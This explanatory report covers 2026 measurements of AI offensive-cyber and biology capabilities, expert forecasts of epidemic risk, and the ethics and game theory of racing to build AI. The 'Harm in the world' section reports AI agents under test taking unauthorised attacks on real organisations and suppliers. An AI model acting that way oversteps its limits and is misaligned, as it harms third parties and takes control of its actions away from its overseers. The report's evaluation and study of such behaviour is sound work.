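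An extrapolation about a dangerous skill proved too slow when checked against data that were not used to make it. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings. Starting from that model, the November rate gives an eight-hour horizon around the start of 2029, and the February rate gives August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are very few, and most of their lengths are based on little human timing data. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been below the frontier. But even if the frontier horizon was twice as long, each date would be only one doubling time earlier, still well after May 2026.

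AISI's measurements now have the same problem as METR's. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. With the limit, AISI understates what they can do, since it allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger tests and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. In a later post, AISI showed that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so the doubling time depends partly on the limit used.

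Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method with ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At 5.7 months the horizon grows about fourfold in a year, and at 4.7 months almost sixfold. The similar results support the arithmetic, but all the groups assume that human working time measures difficulty for AI.

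#### The range that was supposed to last

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges AISI had at the time. These networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation, Zero Energy, models a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has strong security controls, and the simulation's builders did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the model. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra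 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the versions the public can use. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and it had no real users or cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start.

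These conditions limit what the test can show about any real organisation. They matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

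### Who declares a danger level

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which level of capability counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group of staff reviews test results and recommends a level, and the company's leaders decide. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

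In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had launched a model at that level. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical, and on 1 September, about seven months after the first High launch, it declared that Astra had.

Those dates depend on companies' judgment as well as on what their models can do. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so the February date is when it stopped being confident that the model was below the threshold. A company may declare a level early out of caution or late to protect sales. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey had to allow for this when they forecast OpenAI's levels.

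Outside testers provide a partial check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly stronger, which fits OpenAI's decision to raise its level. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and both did better on "hard" ones than on "medium" ones, so the human difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges are hard for AI. The results can't show whether Astra is Critical, because there is no agreed way to match Irregular's tiers to OpenAI's levels.

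The Zero Energy result is more directly relevant. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they did their own research to achieve it. However, the targets were simulated, and the definition concerns what a model could do in the real world.

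### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

In biology, the main fear is that AI will help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that people usually learn from each other. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether access to AI makes a difference.

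Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

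Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would probably have detected. They calculated that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

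The partial results slightly favour AI. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

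The transcripts suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly that novices couldn't easily recognize. People with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to get the right ones. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

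AISI's own research points to a larger benefit at the planning stage. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, because someone can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. Extrapolating from how well AI writes plans to how many people could make a virus ignores the difficulty of carrying out those plans, which is where most of the trial's participants failed.

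#### What the trial can't show about 2026

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. Much stronger models have appeared since, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of worst-case risk. A later model that made fewer mistakes about DNA assembly could remove one of the main obstacles they saw.

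But the trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and tested the steps separately. A participant who completed all the core tasks would still have been far from able to carry out a whole project alone. The trial's limitations work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from this trial which matters more for 2026 models.

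### What experts expected

Biology also provides a rare check on experts' forecasts of a dangerous capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The participants also estimated the risk if AI reached various capabilities. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

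Most of the participating experts thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to check this forecast and found that o3 already performed at that level by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they had expected.

The trial surprised forecasters in the other direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists forecast the trial's main result before seeing it.

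| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 virologists. These errors are a reason not to infer from test scores how much AI will help people, but they don't show that people always overestimate that help. The forecasters were judging models that were already out, and a long-range forecast could easily underestimate the help.

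Respondents changed their estimates of danger only slightly after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected only slow improvement if the trial were repeated with newer models, with a median forecast that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

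#### Converting a capability into a risk

Several groups have tried to estimate how much a given capability would raise the risk of an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimates on historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. The estimates below are for a single year, and each study defines the epidemic slightly differently.

| Assumed finding | Source | Risk without it | Risk with it |
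|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% |
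| 10 percentage points more science students can make a virus as complex as influenza, and an operational study also shows significant results | *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The median expert gave a slightly higher risk for the test score in the first row than for the second row, where half of non-experts can actually make a virus, even though a test score is only a sign that AI might help people make one. This suggests that the experts didn't have a stable idea of how capability turns into harm, and that each percentage should be treated as a rough guess.

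Later estimates also don't seem to reflect the experts' conditional forecast. The experts forecast that the risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, given a test result that was known by spring 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their respondents after August 2025, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because different people answered a slightly different question, but it suggests that either the original forecast was too high or the later one is too low.

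### Harm in the world

The clearest cases of AI systems causing trouble in 2026 involved no criminals. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI then reported that agents in one of its routine tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack.

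These cases are evidence that skills measured in tests can work on real systems, which AISI's ranges alone could not establish. They also show that AI can cause harm without anyone wanting to misuse it. The agents belonged to the organisations testing them, so forecasters who pictured a criminal using a chatbot were wrong about the sequence of events.

The incidents are weaker evidence of how often such harm will happen. They occurred when containment failed during tests of dangerous skills, for which developers often switch safeguards off. Their number depends on the models' ability, but also on how many tests developers run and how well they isolate them. None came close to the mass deaths or permanent loss of control in the gravest forecasts. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic took them seriously enough to pause some of their work.

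Simulations let researchers test different models under the same conditions. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on a target's suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models did. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. A more capable model might attack more often because it is more inclined to or because its attempts succeed more often, and each explanation would call for a different policy response.

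There is also evidence of people using AI to attack others. AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

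These reports don't compare the attacks with what would have happened without AI. Hackers attacked governments long before they had AI, and an attack in which they used it might have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, without much changing their goals. If that is right, AI's contribution will appear as a rise in the number and speed of familiar attacks, which is difficult to see in a handful of cases. Help Net Security points out that even AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the evidence here includes no cybersecurity equivalent of the laboratory trial.

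### Early warning or one cause among several

People who accept all of this evidence still disagree about how much rising capability should worry them. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning researcher who found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, has compared it with the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. Scientists could track that rise for decades before most of the damage from climate change appeared. A higher level of carbon dioxide is not itself a flood or a drought, but people who waited for floods before acting would have acted late.

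The best evidence for treating AI capability this way is the order of events. AISI was measuring rapid growth in hacking skill by November 2025, before AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026. The virology result also came years before experts expected it. In both cases, watching the tests would have given more warning than relying on expert opinion or waiting for harm.

Physics connects carbon dioxide to warming, and climate scientists have spent decades estimating how much warming a doubling of its concentration causes. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much danger a given increase in AI capability causes, which limits the comparison. The table of epidemic risks above is an attempt at one, but its first two rows are not in the expected order.

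Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, which happens much more slowly than capability improves. They also think that the most effective defences against misuse often lie outside the AI model. For example, a company can protect itself from AI-written phishing emails with the same filters and login checks that stop other phishing emails. Better tools for finding software flaws also help defenders, who can search their own code first.

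The laboratory trial is the best evidence here for that view, since models with excellent test scores gave novices little measurable help. The experts' forecasts also support it. They thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and stopping people from bypassing models' safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, even if half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help. If they are right, most of the danger from that capability depends on choices people make after it exists.

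But those defences work only if somebody puts them in place in time. The DNA screening in the experts' scenario was a legal requirement across major economies. In cybersecurity, Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and admitted that none of his advice was new. Many organisations had not followed it when attackers were slower. Engadget reports that the NCSC now tells organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

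Testing models against active defenders would help decide between the two views. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenders to its evaluations, and the next version of Zero Energy will test models that start outside the network as well as inside it. If alert human defenders can still stop the newest models, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument becomes much stronger. If they can't, even organisations that have followed all the standard advice will be at risk, and the capability curve will be a better guide to danger than it has been so far.

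## The reasoning behind "others would build it anyway"

Several of the executives who lead the field warn that AI is becoming dangerous but keep building it, partly because they think the same systems would appear without them. The one holding back could be an employee, a company or a country, and someone different would replace each of them, so evidence about one kind of replacement is little help in judging the others.

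### The employee, the company and the country

An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company can expect the company to hire someone else. The philosopher William MacAskill used this reasoning in a 2014 paper on career choice. He argued that it is sometimes permissible to take a morally dubious but well-paid job and give much of the salary to charity, because the harm would happen whoever held the job. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei describes "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", which he faced years before he founded Anthropic.

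Someone will usually fill the job, but refusing it can still have an effect. When one person leaves a labour market, pay has to rise a little to attract a replacement, and at the higher pay employers hire slightly fewer people. In a simple model of supply and demand, total employment falls by this fraction of a job:

d / (d + s)

Here d is how strongly employers' demand responds to pay, and s is how strongly the supply of workers responds. If the two are equal, one refusal removes half a job. Many people can do ordinary programming, so s is large and one refusal removes only a small fraction of a job. Very few people can lead frontier AI research at any salary, so a refusal by one of them removes closer to a whole job.

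Companies fear that a less careful rival would lead. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, presents the company's existence as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier. The argument also has a purely commercial version. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, no company wants to slow down first, because every week it holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

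Amodei argues that a careful company changes what its rivals do. He says Anthropic is not rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the whole field.

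When the argument is about countries, the rival is almost always China. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that when Jake Tapper of CNN asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about the executives' calls for a slowdown, Johnson answered, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes a similar argument from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

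Johnson also said it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down themselves. But Chinese companies would gain as much ground from a voluntary American slowdown as from one required by law, so his argument about China counts against both and can't explain why he objects only to the one Congress imposes. He may have had other reasons, since he also said that any action has "got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

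Amodei shares this fear of China but reaches a different conclusion. The September essay gives two reasons for the fear, which are quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, those projects could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. But Amodei treats this as a limit on how much to slow down. In a passage Qian quotes, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to combine pacing with measures that keep the lead as large as possible, such as controls on chip exports.

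The same belief about China can support either no slowdown or a slowdown of several months, depending on whether those months are worth having. Amodei thinks they are, because researchers can now learn a great deal about safety from existing models. He thinks the models in 2023 were too weak for extra time to have helped much.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

Suppose the replacement really would do the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes it acceptable to do it yourself.

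Bernard Williams's best-known example on this subject, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, written with J. J. C. Smart), closely resembles an AI researcher's situation. George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him. He also knows that the job would otherwise go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Taking the job would therefore slow the research down.

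Williams was criticising utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On that view George should obviously accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what we fail to stop others doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also a central part of who he is. Williams thought utilitarianism attacks his integrity by requiring him to abandon that opposition whenever other people's plans make doing so the efficient choice.

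In Williams's example, George has a reason to refuse the job even though someone else would take it and refusing makes things slightly worse. The example doesn't prove that accepting would be wrong. Williams's critics reply that George would be putting his own integrity ahead of the people the weapons might kill. The argument is also much weaker for a government than for a person. A minister deciding on a moratorium is responsible for the safety of the country's citizens, so personal integrity is a poor reason to leave them worse off.

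Jonathan Glover took the counterfactual argument more seriously in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). People who say it makes no difference may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else will do it if they don't. Glover thought these claims needed different answers.

To answer people who think their contribution is too small to matter, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so this time each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but every bowl still ends up empty. If a harm too small to notice counts as zero, then nobody did anything wrong in the second raid. Glover concluded instead that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the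 harm. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who is one of several thousand people building a dangerous system.

Glover accepted that "somebody else will do it" can sometimes be a good argument. He rejected the absolute rule, drawn from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because he thought it put a person's own purity ahead of other people's interests. But he also thought that people who argue that they are replaceable tend to leave out side effects. A refusal can set an example that others follow, and each person who goes along makes it easier for the next to do the same.

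Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explained why being replaceable can matter in one case and fail to excuse someone in another. In one example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. You should go, because the miners will survive either way. It would be a mistake to count staying as saving a quarter of the hundred.

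Parfit then described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. He argued that an act that makes nothing worse can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

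The AI industry resembles the two gunmen more than it resembles George's laboratory, because the rivals are already building similar systems. If Parfit is right, no company can excuse itself by citing its rivals, since each of them could do the same. His principle gives the companies a joint reason to find an agreement, but it doesn't tell a company what to do if the others refuse to stop. A company that cites its rivals while lobbying against any joint limit has a much weaker excuse.

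### A model of a race between careful and careless teams

Researchers have turned to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, because ethics can't determine how rivals will behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential early model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

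score = c − s

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by a capability gap of Δ. The leader is winning with safety level s, so the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It is worse off doing this as long as:

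s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, capped at 1. If it is more careful than that, the runner-up will take fewer precautions and overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

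Adding teams makes disaster more likely here because it narrows the average gap between the best two teams. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, that gap is 1/(n + 1) for n teams. The chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities vary more widely, the gaps are larger and the leader can take more care. Extra teams and extra enmity therefore increase the danger most when taking risks matters more than skill, which is one of the main results of *Racing to the Precipice*.

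Information about teams' capabilities also increases the danger in this model, which surprised the researchers. If a team knows nothing about anyone's capability, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning only slightly. When every team knows the exact gap, a small cut can decide the race, so the temptation is stronger. Public rankings of how far each company trails might therefore do some harm, although the model leaves out their possible benefits, such as helping countries check that others are keeping an agreement.

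This model supports part of the counterfactual argument, because a leader that takes more care than its lead allows loses to a less careful team. But it also leaves room for restraint, since the leader can use its lead to be safer. Halving enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety as doubling its lead, while Amodei's near-term plan concentrates on the lead.

The model's main limits are that teams choose once, can't negotiate, and can't watch each other and respond. The *AI race* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, so it applies to any technology where the first to finish takes most of the benefits and teams can finish sooner by relaxing precautions.

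#### When a disaster is worse than losing

In the 2013 model, a rival's safe win and a disaster are both worth 0 under maximum enmity, so nothing is worse than the rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the 2026 model of two states described earlier, drops this assumption. In it, a catastrophe causes a loss C, which can be many times larger than the value of winning, and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

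A simplified version of its numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the two states are equally capable and that a state which races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. The expected payoffs for one state are:

| This state | The rival | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
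| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If the rival races, racing is better in both columns. The 15% risk exists whatever this state does, so its choice affects only who wins. This is the counterfactual argument, and in this case it is correct.

If the rival pauses, whether a state does better by racing depends on C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. When C is 1, racing is still better, so both sides would have a reason to cheat on a pause agreement. When C is 4, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. The preference switches when C is about 2.3. The situation where both prefer to pause together is called Trust in the original model, and the obstacle is that neither side can be sure the other will pause.

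The original model also allows for unequal states and for a pausing state that wins anyway, which adds two situations. In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe enough to pause without any assurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sees a chance to overtake it. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* calls Amodei's essay a Subversion document, since the essay assumes that China won't stop and aims to keep it from catching up. The column objects that in the model, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, while Amodei relies on restricting China's chips. But the size of the capability gap is also one of the model's variables, so restricting chips could matter too.

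*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the worst case in the table, where both states race even though each expects a loss. A player there compares leading only with following, and races because −0.18 is better than −0.60. The paper argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to help because they don't change the payoffs. That seems right for the column where C is 1. In the other column the payoffs already favour a joint pause, so the two sides mainly need a reliable way to check on each other.

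### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 article for *Time* that AI is not like a classic arms race. In an arms race, each side is better off with more weapons than its rival, and somebody can win. With AI, the winner might be the AI system itself. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could get there by walking carefully, but one person may sprint for fear that somebody else will sprint first, and the ice could break under them all.

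Grace thinks C in the table is large. Her comparison can't show how thick the ice is, so it won't convince someone who thinks the ice is thick. It does show that "they will do it if we don't" is an incomplete reason. A person who believes somebody else is about to run across thin ice has good reason to try to stop them, and no obvious reason to run too.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander questions how much the winner of an AI race would gain. He points out that whoever first developed electricity, cars or computers didn't go on to rule the world, and that every developed country ended up with all three. If AI is similar, being a year or two late matters little. Being first matters enormously only if AI improves so fast that no one can catch the leader. But losing control of AI is also most likely in that case, so anyone who thinks the race matters should worry about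 safety too.

He later made a more practical argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He calculates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. He argues that safety rules would affect a lead that size so little that nobody can be sure whether they would help or hurt. He also thinks China's leaders aren't really racing to superintelligence, but accept being somewhat behind on models and plan to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. His argument concerns modest regulation, and he was not claiming that the United States could stop for years without consequences.

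*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the opposite case. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. AI could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also thinks a large lead is good for safety, because the greatest danger is a close race in which both sides are too frightened of each other to be careful. This matches what Armstrong and colleagues found.

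This argument depends on what *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls the theoretical DSA-AI thesis, that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom, who coined the term, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", so the thesis claims much more than that China would have better drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, which a lead on a benchmark doesn't provide. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as attacking the other's infrastructure without being detected.

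He also finds a contradiction in the essay. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI might escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same AI will obey its government. Amodei partly addresses this, since one of his two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects would take more safety risks. But the two reasons conflict, because if a Chinese project is likely to lose control of its AI, China can't count on using that AI to dominate anybody, and Beijing has its own reasons to slow down.

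### How long a one-sided stop lasts

Much of this dispute is about how much time a leader can gain by stopping alone. The following formula is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a leader stops for P months and its nearest follower is L months behind, meaning the follower would need L months at the leader's former pace to reach the leader's current position. The follower advances at v times that pace, so if v is 0.5 it is half as fast as the leader was.

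The follower reaches the leader's position after L/v months. Until then nobody builds anything more capable than what the leader already has. If the leader starts again sooner, the standstill ends when it does. The frontier is therefore held up for the smaller of the two:

months held up = min(P, L/v)

Suppose the leader stops for 12 months and the follower is seven months behind, roughly the average gap between Chinese and American models that ChinaTalk cites. If the follower keeps up the leader's former pace (v = 1), the stop delays the frontier by seven months, and the follower is five months ahead by the end of the year. If the follower moves at half that pace (v = 0.5), it would need 14 months to catch up, so the stop delays the frontier by the full 12 months and the leader resumes with a one-month lead.

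For each month the leader stops, it loses v months of its lead, where v is the follower's speed. At a speed of 1 it loses one month, and at 0.5 it loses half a month. If the follower speeds up, the lead runs out sooner. At a speed of 1.4, a seven-month lead lasts five months.

The formula also covers a slowdown, which is closer to what Amodei proposes. Suppose the leader continues at a fraction u of its former pace. The follower closes the gap at a rate of v − u, so it catches up after L/(v − u) months if it is faster than the slowed leader. In each of those months the leader gives up 1 − u months of progress. The total delay before the follower takes over is:

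L × (1 − u) / (v − u)

If v is 1, the numerator and denominator cancel, and the delay is exactly L however much the leader slows down. Amodei's limit is therefore correct if the follower keeps moving at the leader's old pace. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower to three-quarters, a seven-month lead produces a 14-month delay. If the follower also slows to half speed, it never catches up.

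For a single company, L is usually much smaller. The AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, so if they move at equal speeds, a company that stops alone delays the frontier by at most two months. The argument is therefore strongest for single companies and has little bearing on a limit that applies to all of them. If every American company stops, the nearest follower is the best Chinese company, and L is several times larger. Amodei's plan relies on this difference, since its second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits.

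The formula leaves out other drawbacks and benefits of stopping. A company that stops may lose researchers it can't easily replace and so be slower when it starts again. If a follower overtakes it at half speed, the frontier also moves slowly for as long as the leader stays out, so the total delay can be longer than the standstill. The formula also doesn't show whether seven months would be enough to make AI safer.

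### What has to be true of the rivals

Holding back changes almost nothing only if the leader's rivals are willing and able to build the system, are close behind, and would act the same whatever the leader does.

The evidence about China's willingness to build superintelligence is mixed. Alexander thinks its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, while the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Wu set out a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The roadmap makes it reasonable to fear that China would build superintelligence anyway, even though it comes from a company and not the government. Whether Chinese companies could follow through depends mainly on chips and on how much they learn from American models.

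People who make the counterfactual argument usually pay least attention to the leader's influence on its competitors. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies could slow down and still keep their lead, because Chinese companies would gain less from following them. In the formula, v falls when u does. If v falls far enough, the "others" in the argument are able to build it partly because of the leader's progress.

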